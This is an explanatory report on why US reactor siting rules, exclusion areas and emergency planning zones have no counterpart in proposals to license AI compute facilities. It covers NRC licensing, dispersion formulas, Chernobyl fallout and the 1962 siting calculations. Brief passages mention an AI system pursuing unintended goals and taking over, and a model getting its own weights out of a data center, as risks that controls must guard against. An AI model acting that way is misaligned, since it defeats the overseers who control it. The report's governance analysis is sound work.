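# Why reactor siting rules and emergency planning zones have no counterpart for AI compute facilities

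## Reactor licenses and the proposals to license AI data centers

US reactor siting rules govern how far a nuclear power plant must be from the people around it. Emergency planning zones are the areas around a plant where officials plan in advance who would shelter, who would evacuate, and by which roads. Both are part of the licensing system of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency responsible for civilian reactors and nuclear materials. Since 2023, a large software company and several researchers have proposed licensing artificial intelligence (AI) in a comparable way, in some versions including the data centers where companies build and run the most capable systems. Reactors are one of the precedents in that debate. Whether distance rules would be useful for a data center depends on what they do for a reactor and which parts of a reactor license concern distance.

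### What a reactor license covers

No company may build or operate a commercial nuclear power plant in the United States without NRC approval. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes two routes to approval. In the older one, the company gets a construction permit and later an operating license. In the newer one, which the agency created in 1989, a combined license allows the company to build the plant and then start the reactor once the NRC has confirmed that the finished plant passed inspections and tests specified in advance.

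On either route, the applicant files an analysis of the design, the site and a range of hypothetical accidents. NRC staff then review the site, including its surrounding population, earthquakes, weather, geology and water. They also review the plant's design, routine discharges and likely response to those accidents, as well as the applicant's technical qualifications and the emergency plans. An independent committee of experts also reviews the application, and the law requires a public hearing before construction can begin.

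The 1989 rules also let applicants get the site and the reactor design approved separately. The NRC can issue an early site permit before anyone has chosen a reactor for the site, and it can certify a reactor design before anyone has chosen where to build it. A company that later applies for a combined license can cite either approval, or both, and the NRC does not reopen the questions it has already settled. So the NRC itself distinguishes, at least roughly, between site conditions and other conditions.

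An older NRC brochure, *Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, gives a fuller list of the requirements for an early site permit. The applicant must mark out an exclusion area, the land from which it has the authority to remove people. It must describe the current and future population around the site, including the thinly settled zone next to the plant and the nearest towns. It must also identify physical features, such as a drawbridge, that could hinder an emergency plan.

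| Subject of the review | Site or plant | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion area, nearby population, distance to towns | Site | Radiation from an accident reaching many people |
| Emergency plans | Site | People staying where the radiation is going |
| Earthquakes, flooding, nearby industry | Site | The surroundings damaging the plant |
| Reactor design and response to accidents | Plant | An accident starting or getting worse |
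| Operator's technical qualifications | Plant | Mistakes in running the reactor |
| Physical protection of the plant and its nuclear material | Plant | Theft and sabotage |

Some of the site rows cover threats to the plant, such as an earthquake or an explosion at a nearby chemical works. Almost any expensive building faces some version of these threats, and a data center on a flood plain certainly does. The population rules instead protect neighbors from the plant, and they presuppose that something can leave the building and hurt people who live close by.

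Even an early site permit depends partly on the reactor. The applicant does not have to choose a design, but it must give the number, type and power level of the plants it has in mind (or a range), the most they would discharge, and the radiation doses that would follow from hypothetical accidents. The NRC cannot judge whether a town is far enough away without some estimate of the radioactive material that could reach it.

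These rules may soon loosen. On July 1, 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed what it called its most comprehensive update to reactor licensing in decades, including more flexible siting criteria and emergency planning zones fitted to each plant's design. The agency would still prefer sparsely populated areas, but it would accept a denser one if an assessment of the risks and benefits to society justified it (*A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, Nuclear News, 2026). Nothing about siting was final by late October. The first major reactor rule completed in this overhaul concerns test data from government demonstration projects (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). The NRC's chairman expected the whole effort to continue well into 2027 (Murphy, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, Reuters, 2026).

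### Clusters, training and weights

A frontier cluster is a very large group of AI chips, joined by fast network links, that can train or run the most capable models. *Governing AI* (Smith, 2023), a policy blueprint by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, describes an early example. Staff of the AI company OpenAI in San Francisco developed GPT-4 on a supercomputer that Microsoft had built for them just west of Des Moines, Iowa. It had more than 285,000 ordinary processor cores and more than 10,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. When it opened in 2020, it was among the world's five most powerful supercomputers. Clusters have grown enormously since then.

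During training, chips process a huge body of data, billions of pages of text in the case of a language model, and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. The finished weights are a set of files, and anyone who has a copy and enough suitable chips can run the model. Smith remarked in 2023 that it was "currently trivial to move model weights across borders".

Inference means running a finished model to produce answers or actions. It also takes a lot of computing but, as Smith pointed out, it does not need the same highly specialized hardware as training, and companies do it in data centers in several countries at once. Customers send requests and receive results over the internet, and most never learn which data center handled them. A workload is any particular computation on a cluster, such as a training run or one customer's use of a model. The size of a training run is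 usually given in FLOP, the number of individual arithmetic operations, and a compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a legal duty begins.

An AI model's developers, the cluster that trained it, the data center that runs it and the person who uses it can be in four different places, whereas a reactor and its fuel are together on one site.

### Who has proposed licenses, and for what

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress to require licenses for the most capable AI models. Smith published his blueprint about a week later. He backed Altman's request and argued that a government could not enforce model licenses effectively unless it also licensed the data centers where companies develop and deploy the models.

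The model license would involve advance notice of large training runs, risk assessments, internal and external testing before release, and monitoring afterward. Smith suggested first using a compute threshold to decide which models the license covers, then soon switching to a test of what a model can do, because better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same amount of computing.

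Smith described a data center license that would require operators to show technical capability in cybersecurity, physical security, "safety architecture" and, potentially, compliance with export controls. Licensed operators would then have continuing duties.

- It would protect the models in its care from attack, and exchange information about threats with the developers and the regulator.
- Where the use was sensitive, it would have to know which customers were using a model. Smith took this from banking, where "know your customer" rules help to catch money laundering. He also floated the idea of reporting any use of computing that looks like a large training run.
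- It could help to enforce export controls.
- It would keep the ability to step in when an AI system that manages critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, behaves in ways nobody intended.

Smith called this last one a safety brake and compared it to the brake that stops an elevator when the cable snaps. There would be two brakes, one in the software and one in the licensed data center.

Nothing on this list depends on who lives near the building. Physical security comes closest to a site condition, but its purpose is to protect the machines from intruders, not to keep the public away from a hazard as a reactor's exclusion area does. Export controls depend on which country the chips are in, but not on how far they are from the next town. Smith cited the regulation of telecommunications networks and critical infrastructure as his models. He also mentioned the nuclear industry, aviation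 and cars as fields where engineers already practice system safety. Microsoft had a stake in the proposal, since it runs data centers of this type and could probably meet such requirements more easily than a small competitor. Smith seems to have anticipated this complaint, as he wrote that a license for infrastructure work should be open to operators other than the giant cloud companies, including utilities that build their own facilities.

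That September, Smith (2023) repeated the core of the proposal to a Senate subcommittee. His written testimony, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, supported a framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley that included a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. He gave two reasons for including data centers, both about access to the machines. He argued that an attacker who gets into the computing infrastructure can tamper with the models it runs, and that an operator with the right controls can stop a system after the developer's own safeguards have failed.

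Researchers are the ones who have explicitly borrowed from reactor law. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how American courts would treat "approval regulation", in which a company must demonstrate safety before the government lets it proceed. Mark and Scher applied the idea to training a model, releasing its weights and opening it to outside users. They did not specifically endorse making this a priority, but they thought it could survive in court if Congress passed a new law to authorize it. To show how it might work, they used three agencies as examples, including the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for its certification of designs and the Food and Drug Administration for its sequence of stages with a regulator involved at each.

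Mark and Scher took accident prevention from the NRC. A reactor developer has to satisfy the agency to get both a construction permit and an operating license, and the finished plant has to include features that prevent accidents. They called that requirement directly applicable to AI and gave two examples: air-gapping (keeping a computer physically disconnected from outside networks) and exfiltration prevention (stopping anyone, including the model itself, from getting the weights out). Both would fall under design and operation in a reactor license. The backgrounder they cite for the NRC's process lists site characteristics, beginning with the surrounding population, as the first subject of review, but they adopted nothing from that item and gave no reason.

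### The nuclear comparison in AI research

That selective borrowing looks typical. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 English-language works that draw on nuclear history or institutions to make recommendations about AI. She sorted them by the problem they address: the early control of a new technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Much of this literature is about bombs and treaties, including the failed postwar plan to put atomic energy under international control, deterrence between rival powers, and whether AI needs something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programs around the world. When these works compare AI chips to anything nuclear, the comparison is usually to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a weapon needs, because a government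 can try to control the supply of chips and of fissile material.

Power stations come up mainly under domestic safety regulation, which Hatz describes as a relatively new category. The works in it draw lessons from nuclear power, aviation, medicine and finance about risk management, government oversight, liability and incident reporting. One recommends "affirmative safety", under which developers must show that they keep certain risks below a level fixed in advance. Others consider the NRC and the FAA as models for an AI regulator, or nuclear liability law, with its caps and compulsory insurance, as a model for compensation after an AI disaster. Hatz's section does not mention siting, evacuation or distance from towns. This is thin evidence that the works ignore siting, because the section covers some seven of them in about a page, and any of them could contain a remark on siting that a reviewer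 would reasonably leave out.

A second paper from 2025, *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues), is a better test because it deliberately draws on civilian nuclear power rather than weapons. It compares a reactor meltdown with a takeover by an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend, so it is a likely place to find a proposal for evacuation zones. Its nuclear lessons, however, are about organizations and money, and none is about siting. The paper argues that AI companies should engage with the kind of uncomfortable safety problems that Japan's nuclear industry overlooked before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, and should document the risks they accept. It also argues that an AI company, like a nuclear operator, should be held responsible for harm done by third parties if poor security made it possible.

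Critics of the whole comparison between AI and nuclear technology come closer to explaining why reactor siting rules have no AI counterpart. Hatz reports their objections that AI is software while nuclear technology is physical, and that AI is hard to detect and monitor. In one of the works she reviews, Girish Sastry and colleagues observe that the spread of released model weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful despite such differences, because learning that a successful nuclear policy would probably fail for AI is itself informative. But these critics mostly discuss treaties and inspections, and they do not apply their objections to reactor siting or emergency zones.

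The discussion therefore omits site conditions, which it should cover. The conditions that protect a plant from its surroundings would be of some use for a compute facility, since floods and earthquakes ruin computers as well. For the exclusion area, the distance from towns and the evacuation plan, someone would have to fill in the part of the application on doses from hypothetical accidents. They would have to state what leaves the building, how much of it reaches a person a mile away, and how much less reaches a person ten miles away.

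When these authors discuss nuclear safety regulation, they neither adopt its distance rules nor argue against adopting them. They may have thought the answer too obvious to write down, or may never have considered the question. The claim that such rules would do nothing about the main dangers of a frontier cluster is therefore this report's inference from what the nuclear rules require and how AI causes harm. Neither Smith, Hatz nor anyone else named here makes that claim.

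## How distance lowers the radiation dose from an accident

Engineers can estimate what radioactive material would leave a reactor building in an accident and how much of it would reach a person one mile or ten miles away. They trace the material outward from the damaged fuel. Some of it stays behind or decays on the way, and the rest spreads through more and more air.

### From damaged fuel to a person

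The fuel in a working reactor accumulates fission products, the fragments of split atoms, nearly all of which are radioactive at first. If the fuel loses its cooling, it can overheat and melt, and the fission products start to escape. Gases such as xenon and krypton escape most easily, followed by volatile elements such as iodine, while most of the rest stays in or near the melted fuel. *Planning Basis for the Development of State and Local Government Radiological Emergency Response Plans* (1978), by a joint task force of the NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), describes this order and contains much of the reasoning behind American emergency zones.

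The source term is the amount, type and timing of the radioactive material that an accident releases. A definition that NRC staff proposed in 1999 also included the material's physical and chemical form, which matters because a gas drifts past a house while particles settle on the roof and garden. NRC guidance expresses the source term as the fraction of each group of elements in the core, such as iodine, cesium or tellurium, that comes out in each phase of the accident. These fractions are estimates, and the NRC has revised them. According to its *Nuclear Power Reactor Source Term*, the agency worked for decades from assumptions made in 1962 and later accepted models of how fission products behave in severe accidents. It sharply raised its figures for tellurium after more recent experiments.

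The material then has to get out of the containment, the thick sealed structure around the reactor. For the accident used to judge sites, NRC staff in the 1970s assumed that all the xenon and krypton and half the radioactive iodine entered the containment, which stayed shut but leaked slowly. For worse accidents, NRC and EPA put the release at thousands of curies (a unit of radioactivity) if the molten core melts down through the containment, and at hundreds of millions if the containment bursts. Other things being equal, every dose downwind rises in proportion to the release, so a distance that is ample for one accident can be far too short for another.

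The wind carries radioactive material released from the reactor away as a plume. People under the plume receive gamma radiation from it and from material that has settled on the ground, and they also breathe some of the material in. Contaminated food and water can add to the dose for months. Milk is the main concern for iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland. Where cows graze under the plume, the thyroid dose from drinking their milk can be about 300 times the dose from breathing the air.

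### The dispersion formula

The NRC's method for calculating how much a plume thins out before it reaches the boundaries around a plant is in Regulatory Guide 1.145, or NRC's *Atmospheric Dispersion Models for Potential Accident Consequence Assessments at Nuclear Power Plants* (1982). For a release at ground level and a person standing on the plume's centerline, the basic formula is

χ/Q = 1 / (π σy σz u)

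- χ (chi) is the concentration of radioactive material in the air where the person stands, for example in curies per cubic meter.
- Q is the release rate, for example in curies per second.
- σy is the plume's sideways spread in meters, measured as a standard deviation.
- σz is its vertical spread, measured the same way.
- u is the wind speed in meters per second.

The guide's equation for a leak from a building is the formula above with one more term, which accounts for the turbulence that wind creates as it passes around the reactor building.

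The formula divides the amount released in one second by the volume of a slice of the plume. The slice is u meters long because the wind carries the release that far in one second. The plume is densest in the middle and thins toward its edges along a bell curve. Since it cannot spread into the ground, its centerline is as concentrated as a uniform plume with a cross-section of π σy σz square meters, so the formula uses that area for the slice.

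The plume grows wider and taller with distance because turbulent eddies push each puff of it randomly up, down and sideways, and they have had twice as long to act on a puff two miles out as on one a mile out. The rate of spread depends on the weather. On a sunny afternoon with a light wind, rising warm air mixes the plume quickly into the air around it. On a calm, clear night, the air lies in stable layers and the plume stays narrow and concentrated. Meteorologists sort these conditions into classes from A, the most turbulent, to G, the most stable.

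If σy grew in proportion to distance and σz as the square root of distance, their product would grow as distance to the power 1.5, and the concentration would fall by the same factor. The dose from breathing would fall in proportion, since it is the concentration multiplied by the breathing rate, the time spent in the plume and a factor for how harmful each substance is. The NRC and EPA adopted a rule close to this. They wrote that the dose from a ground-level release falls as distance to a power between 1.5 and 3, depending on the weather, and that 1.5 is a good approximation both for average conditions and for the still, stable air that the NRC assumes in licensing.

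Close to the plant, the formula seems to err on the high side. *Technical Basis for Regulatory Guide 1.145* (Snell and Jubach, 1981) compiles the evidence, including 1975 tests at the Rancho Seco nuclear plant in California, which used air samplers in arcs up to 800 meters from the reactor. In light winds and stable air, plumes meandered from side to side and became much more dilute than the standard curves predicted. The NRC added a cautious correction for this, based on the low end of the measured spreads, and allowed no additional credit beyond 800 meters, where the tests had no samplers. By 2014 the agency acknowledged in its *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* that Regulatory Guide 1.145 relies on dated algorithms, and it later issued guidance on another method (NRC, 2023).

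### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative and do not predict the dose at any particular plant. They assume that a person half a mile from the reactor would receive 25 rem, the dose limit in the NRC's siting rules, and that the dose is inversely proportional to distance to the power 1.5. The dose at r miles is then 25 × (0.5/r)^1.5 rem. The last column assumes a steady wind of 2 miles per hour in one direction.

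| Distance from reactor | Dose | Share of the half-mile dose | Plume arrives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 miles | 25 rem | 100% | 15 minutes |
| 1 mile | 8.8 rem | 35% | 30 minutes |
| 2 miles | 3.1 rem | 13% | 1 hour |
| 5 miles | 0.79 rem | 3.2% | 2.5 hours |
| 10 miles | 0.28 rem | 1.1% | 5 hours |
| 50 miles | 0.025 rem | 0.1% | 25 hours |

Most of the reduction occurs close to the reactor. Moving from half a mile to two miles away lowers the dose by almost 22 rem, while moving from 10 miles to 50 lowers it by about a quarter of a rem. The 50-mile figure is also the least realistic, because it depends on the wind blowing in the same direction for a whole day.

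The table leaves out radioactive decay, which lowers the dose from short-lived substances as the plume travels. During the five hours that the plume takes to travel ten miles, about 98% of its iodine-134 and about 70% of its krypton-88 would decay. Iodine-131, with a half-life of eight days, would lose only about 2%. Cesium-137, which has a half-life of 30 years and can contaminate land for years, would hardly decay at all.

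Wind direction matters more, because the doses in the table apply only on the plume's centerline, and at any moment most people ten miles from the plant are not under the plume. In stable air with a 2-mile-per-hour wind, the plume would take almost an hour to reach a spot two miles away. NRC and EPA estimated that a person there, given timely warning and no obstacles, could leave its path by walking crosswind for about six minutes. Weather records also suggested an even chance that the wind would shift significantly within two to four hours anywhere in the United States, which would end the exposure of people in the original path and begin it for others.

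People usually have some warning as well. For planning, the task force assumed that a release would begin between half an hour and a day after the start of an accident, and that the plume would then take one to four hours to travel ten miles. People ten miles away would therefore have at least an hour and a half, and possibly more than a day, minus the time it takes to notify them. The weather that gives the highest doses also tends to leave more time, because the slow wind that keeps the plume concentrated takes longer to carry it.

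### Chernobyl's distant fallout

On the morning of April 28, 1986, two days after a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl plant in Ukraine, radiation monitors sounded an alarm more than 700 miles away, at the gates of the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden. The radioactivity seemed to come from workers' shoes, according to *Airborne gamma radiation measurements after the Chernobyl accident*, an account by Sweden's geological survey. The plant's managers suspected a leak at Forsmark and sent away everyone they did not immediately need. By about one o'clock, scientists had found the signature of a reactor accident in an air sample from Stockholm and traced the air back to the western Soviet Union.

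The fallout did not decrease steadily with distance. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (August 1986) reported that the highest deposits in Sweden were around the towns of Gävle and Sundsvall. Cesium-137 on the ground there exceeded 85,000 becquerels per square meter and reached 200,000 in places (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second). Outdoor radiation near Gävle initially rose about a hundredfold, while some of the country's monitoring stations detected no increase.

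Rain accounted for most of the difference. *Patterns of chernobyl fallout in relation to local weather conditions* (Mattsson and Vesanen, 1988) reports that in Göteborg, on Sweden's west coast, a single period of rain on May 8 brought down 99% of the main radioactive substances that reached the ground. Rain washes particles out of the air onto the ground below, however far the cloud has travelled. The basic formula cannot represent this because it describes only how a plume thins out, and Regulatory Guide 1.145 explicitly excludes deposition on the ground.

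The NRC and EPA task force had warned about rain eight years before Chernobyl. Severe accidents can release a lot of heat, which lifts the plume. The task force thought that rain falling through a high plume, possibly many miles away, could then be the most important weather effect.

After Chernobyl, people in the most contaminated parts of Sweden who lived in small wooden houses and spent eight hours a day outdoors would have received about 4 millisieverts (0.4 rem) in 1986. That is more than the worked example gives at ten miles, but the two are only loosely comparable because Chernobyl's release was vastly larger and the Swedish figure covers most of a year rather than the passage of one plume. The Swedish dose is still far too low to cause radiation sickness. Sweden kept dairy cows indoors until local grass was clean enough and told people not to drink rainwater, but it did not evacuate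 these areas.

Fallout also reached upland farms in Britain, including Scottish farms about 2,300 kilometers (1,400 miles) from the reactor (Nuclear Monitor, *Chernobyl restrictions for sheep consumption ending in Scotland; not in Wales*). The government restricted 9,800 holdings with more than four million sheep (Wearne, 2012, *The Removal of Post-Chernobyl Sheep Controls*). Inspectors measured the cesium in live sheep before the animals left the restricted areas. They marked any sheep above 1,000 becquerels per kilogram with paint, and nobody could slaughter it for at least three months, while it ate cleaner feed.

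The last controls, on 335 farms, ended on June 1, 2012, 26 years after the accident. Some sheep still exceeded the limit, but by then the agency had calculated that people who bought all their meat from one affected farm and ate a lot of it would receive an average dose below 0.09 millisieverts (0.009 rem) a year. The restrictions show how far contamination can spread and how long it can last, but they are poor evidence of serious danger to any one person at that distance.

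### Individual and collective dose

A dose too small to matter much to one person may still matter when millions of people receive it. Collective dose is the sum of all individual doses. It is 1,000 person-rem whether a thousand people each receive 1 rem or a million people each receive 0.001 rem. Under the linear no-threshold model, the added risk of cancer is proportional to dose all the way down to zero, so the expected number of extra cancers is the same in both cases.

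Distance is much weaker protection by this measure. Suppose, in the worked example, that people live evenly spread across the land and that the plume's width grows in proportion to distance. Each person at ten miles receives about one thirty-second of the dose at one mile, but a strip of land at ten miles has ten times as many people under the plume, so together they receive about a third as much. Over the whole 50 miles, more than half of the collective dose goes to people who live beyond ten miles. (Decay and deposition along the way would reduce that share.)

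The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection made what it called a very tentative estimate that Chernobyl would give Sweden's population a collective dose of 10,000 person-sieverts over all the years to come. At a risk of about 5% per sievert, a round number common in radiation protection, that would mean about 500 fatal cancers over several decades in a country of eight million, too few to distinguish from the ordinary cancer rate.

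Whether those cancers occur depends on whether the linear model is correct, which is in political dispute. An executive order of May 2025 said that the model lacked a sound scientific basis and directed the NRC to reconsider it, as AIP's FYI reported. The NRC's July 2026 proposal was milder than the order. It would drop the principle of keeping doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" but keep the existing dose limits for workers and the public (NRC, 2026). It would also keep the linear model but narrow where it applies, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules*. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) condemned the proposal but noted that the agency had confirmed the science underlying the model. If very small doses are harmless, most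 of the calculated harm far from an accident would disappear, and distance would protect people better than the linear model implies.

Acute harm is different, and it is the main reason regulators still rely on distance. The NRC and EPA took about 50 rem to the whole body as the dose at which early illness begins and 200 rem as the start of significant early injuries. The danger rises steeply above those levels. *Fukushima and Emergency Planning* (2014) cites a dose-response curve from a 1975 federal study of reactor accidents, on which reducing a whole-body dose from 400 to 200 rads (roughly 200 rem for gamma radiation) cuts the chance of death within 60 days by a factor of about 250, assuming minimal medical treatment. If dose falls as distance to the power 1.5, a person about 60% farther away receives half as much. A few miles can therefore make the difference between probable death and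 almost certain survival, even in an accident that contaminates land much farther out.

Regulators have considered the sum of small doses across a population. In a 1962 paper on the siting criteria, the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, noted that a very large city might need to be farther from a reactor because of "total integrated population dose considerations". But evacuating nearby residents does little to reduce that sum. In the NRC staff's models of accidents in the pools that hold used fuel, early evacuation reduced short-term harm by up to a factor of 100 but did not change long-term cancer deaths or the total dose to society.

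## Exclusion areas, low population zones and distance from towns

In 1950, advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) proposed a rule of thumb for how much empty land a reactor needed around it:

R = 0.01 × √P

R is the radius of the exclusion area in miles, and P is the reactor's thermal power in kilowatts. Thermal power is the heat the reactor produces, about three times the electricity a typical plant sends out. A reactor of 1,000 thermal megawatts (a million kilowatts) would need a radius of 10 miles. A reactor of 3,000 thermal megawatts, roughly the size of a large modern unit, would need a radius of about 17 miles. The radius grows with the square root of the power, so the area grows in proportion to the power. A 17-mile circle covers more than 900 square miles, about three times the land area of New York City.

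Few utilities could have bought that much land near their customers, so reactor builders looked for a substitute for distance.

### Containment in place of distance

In *Determination of Reactor Exclusion Radii* (1958), a letter to the AEC's chairman, C. Rogers McCullough of the AEC's advisory committee on reactor safety wrote that companies were putting containment vessels around power reactors "because adequate exclusion distances are not feasible". A designer could make the vessel four times as strong as the expected pressure required and line it with concrete to stop flying debris. Choosing the right metals for the core would avoid pressure from chemical reactions.

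McCullough did not think these features were strictly equivalent to distance. Distance lowers the dose at the boundary and gives people time to move, even if all the equipment has failed. A containment vessel no longer protects the neighbors once it has burst. But he also warned the chairman not to expect too much from distance, which was not an exact quantity and in most cases did not provide complete safety.

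The AEC then spent three years trying to write the trade-off into rules. It published general siting criteria in May 1959, and most comments opposed them. Critics objected that a regulation would set arbitrary limits and that nobody had the data to support specific ones. In April 1960 a subcommittee under McCullough met to draft new criteria, along with rules for visitors and for growing food inside exclusion areas (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, *Minutes of the Environmental Subcommittee Meeting*, 1960).

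The AEC published the next version of the criteria in *AEC Issues Reactor Site Criteria Guides for Public Comment* (1961). The criteria had three aims. A credible accident should not seriously injure anyone off the site. A worse accident, too unlikely to count as credible, should not cause a "catastrophic" number of deaths. The total dose to the population should be low. The AEC stated that the criteria could not replace its own judgment. A reactor of a novel or unproven design would need a more isolated site, because the AEC was less sure that it would be safe.

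The commission approved the criteria in April 1962 (*AEC Approves Reactor Site Criteria Guides*, 1962). Eight months later, a utility asked to build the world's largest nuclear plant in the middle of New York City.

### The reactor proposed for Queens

On December 10, 1962, Consolidated Edison (Con Ed), New York City's electric utility, applied to build a nuclear plant at Ravenswood, on the Queens bank of the East River, less than two miles from Times Square. According to History News Network's *New York's Nuclear Future That Might Have Been*, the plant would have generated 1,000 megawatts, more than all the other nuclear plants in the country combined.

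Con Ed already ran a power station at Ravenswood and wanted to generate electricity close to the people who used it. Its power lines converged there, according to Urban Omnibus' *A Question About Tomorrow*. A plant in the city would need no long transmission lines, and Time's *Nuclear Energy Atoms Downtown* pointed out that two years' supply of uranium would fit in an ordinary living room. Con Ed also argued that another oil-fired plant would worsen the city's air.

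The company offered engineered protections to compensate for the reactor's closeness to people. Time described "fantastically elaborate safeguards", starting with a 627-ton steel pressure vessel around the core. It also warned that, with millions of people living within a few miles, an explosion that spread the used fuel could do as much harm as the fallout from an atomic bomb.

David Lilienthal, a former chairman of the AEC, opposed the plan. Electricity Forum's *Con Ed's vision of a nuclear future* quotes his testimony that he "would not dream of living in the borough of Queens" beside a large nuclear plant. He argued that New York had an alternative in an ordinary power station, which he believed carried no risk. His argument did not depend on how well the containment would work. Con Ed's point about air pollution was a fair answer to his claim that an ordinary station was free of risk.

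According to Long Island Press' *Fight for a Green Nuclear Free Long Island Continues* (2022), the newspaper quoted an AEC document in 1963 under which a reactor like Con Ed's should be 13.7 miles from the nearest densely populated place. That matches the AEC's published distance for a reactor of 1,000 *thermal* megawatts, but Ravenswood's 1,000 megawatts were electrical. The reactor would have supplied 750 of them and an oil-fired superheater the rest, according to an encyclopedia article, *Ravenswood Nuclear Power Plant*. At ordinary efficiencies, 750 electrical megawatts implies well over 2,000 thermal megawatts. The site was inside the city, and even 13.7 miles was probably too short by the AEC's own method.

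Con Ed withdrew the application in 1964 after residents and the city opposed it and the AEC was skeptical, so the commission never had to rule on whether a good enough containment could justify a reactor among five million people. The statement that introduced the 1962 criteria, included in the NRC's copy of Part 100, had left the question open, on the expectation that operating experience would show how far engineered safeguards could be weighed against isolation.

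### The three distances in Part 100

The criteria are still in force in Part 100 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 100), which now contains two versions. Power reactor applications filed since January 10, 1997 fall under *Non-seismic siting criteria*, which refers to a dose test elsewhere in the regulations. Older applications and test reactors fall under *Determination of exclusion area, low population zone, and population center distance*, whose wording dates from 1962.

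For a new power reactor, the rules come to this:

- A person who stands at the boundary of the exclusion area for any two hours after the release begins must not receive more than 25 rem.
- A person who stands at the outer edge of the low population zone while the whole plume passes must not receive more than 25 rem.
- The nearest densely populated center of more than about 25,000 residents must be at least one and one-third times as far from the reactor as that outer edge.

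The older version sets separate limits of 25 rem to the whole body and 300 rem to the thyroid, and it counts only the first two hours at the exclusion boundary. The newer version combines the external dose and internal organ doses into a single figure and counts the worst two hours, whenever they occur, which matters if the containment holds at first and leaks more later.

The operator must control all activity in the exclusion area, but a highway, railroad or waterway may cross it if the operator has arranged to control the traffic in an emergency.

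The Code of Federal Regulations sets no maximum density or headcount for the low population zone. It requires the zone to have few enough residents for a "reasonable probability" of protecting them in a serious accident, which depends on the roads, the advance planning and where people live within the zone. The distance to the population center is measured to the edge of the settled area, because the city limit does not affect anyone's radiation dose.

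A footnote in the 2012 Code of Federal Regulations explains that 25 rem is a reference value for comparing sites, on the assumption that the accident is exceedingly unlikely, and not a dose that the government considers acceptable for the public. The AEC took the number from a recommendation that radiation workers could receive 25 rem once in a lifetime, in an accident, without its counting toward their exposure record. The NRC and EPA later took twice that dose, 50 rem, as the point at which early illness begins.

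The factor of one and one-third has a less exact basis. According to *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites* (DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues, 1962), the AEC wanted a margin for accidents worse than the one it assumed, because effective protection might be impossible in a large city. It also wanted to limit the total dose to the population. No single criterion easily did both, but the AEC added the population center distance after finding, on several projects, that it roughly served both aims and matched the sites it was already accepting.

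### From an assumed release to a boundary

TID-14844, the AEC paper by DiNunno and colleagues, demonstrates how to calculate siting distances from an assumed accident. The old section of Part 100 still cites it as a point of departure. The calculation starts with a "maximum credible accident", one whose hazard no other believable accident would exceed. For a water-cooled reactor, the paper assumes that a major pipe breaks completely, the coolant escapes and the fuel melts.

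Radioactive iodine determines the size of the low population zone in the example. The steps below are for iodine-131, the most important kind, and a reactor of 1,000 thermal megawatts.

1. After a long period of operation, the fuel contains about 25 million curies of iodine-131.
2. Half of it escapes into the containment building, and half of that sticks to walls and equipment. About 6 million curies remain in the air inside.
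3. The building leaks 0.1% of its air per day. At that rate, most of the iodine-131 decays before it can get out. About 520 curies escape in the first two hours and about 72,000 in total.
4. The wind blows at one meter per second, in stable air, and never changes direction. The dispersion formula then gives the concentration downwind. A person 10 kilometers away, on the centerline, breathes in about 0.0004 curies.
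5. That gives the thyroid about 560 rem. The other kinds of iodine bring the total to about 610.
6. The dose in this model falls as distance to the power 1.5. It drops to the limit of 300 rem at about 16 kilometers, or 10 miles.

The paper's table puts the outer edge of the low population zone at 10.3 miles and the population center a third farther out, at 13.7 miles. The exclusion boundary is at 0.67 miles, because the dose limit there covers two hours instead of the whole leak. The paper also calculates the dose from gamma radiation coming straight through the building's walls, and uses whichever dose requires the greater distance.

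The table below sets some of their results beside the 1950 formula.

| Thermal power | Exclusion radius, 1950 formula | Exclusion area, 1962 | Low population zone, 1962 | Population center, 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 3.2 miles | 0.25 miles | 2.2 miles | 2.9 miles |
| 500 MW | 7.1 miles | 0.43 miles | 6.5 miles | 8.7 miles |
| 1,000 MW | 10 miles | 0.67 miles | 10.3 miles | 13.7 miles |
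| 1,500 MW | 12.2 miles | 0.88 miles | 13.3 miles | 17.7 miles |

For the larger reactors, the low population zone of 1962 was about as wide as the exclusion area of 1950. People could now live on nearly all of that land, as long as there were few enough of them to protect. This change was possible because the whole calculation depends on the assumption that the containment stays shut.

DiNunno and colleagues acknowledged that their numbers were rough. Most of their assumptions exaggerated the dose. Allowing for shifts in wind direction, for instance, would lower it by a factor of 2 to 50, and sprays or filters in the building could lower it by a factor of 10 to 1,000. But the total release into the building could in theory be six times as large as they assumed, and the release of long-lived substances up to 99 times as large. If the containment failed at the outset, the consequences would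 be worse by "many orders of magnitude".

TID-14844 also compares the method's distances with those of 15 reactors that companies had built or proposed. Two were closer to a population center than the calculation allowed, and four had smaller exclusion areas, including Con Ed's first reactor, with 0.30 miles instead of 0.48. The rest met or exceeded the calculated distances. This is weaker support than it appears, because the method was meant to give results that resembled current practice. The AEC had been approving sites by judgment, and TID-14844 seems partly to put that judgment into numbers. The exclusion distance for a 1,000-megawatt reactor was 0.53 miles in the 1961 draft and grew by about a quarter in a year, although the dose limits did not change.

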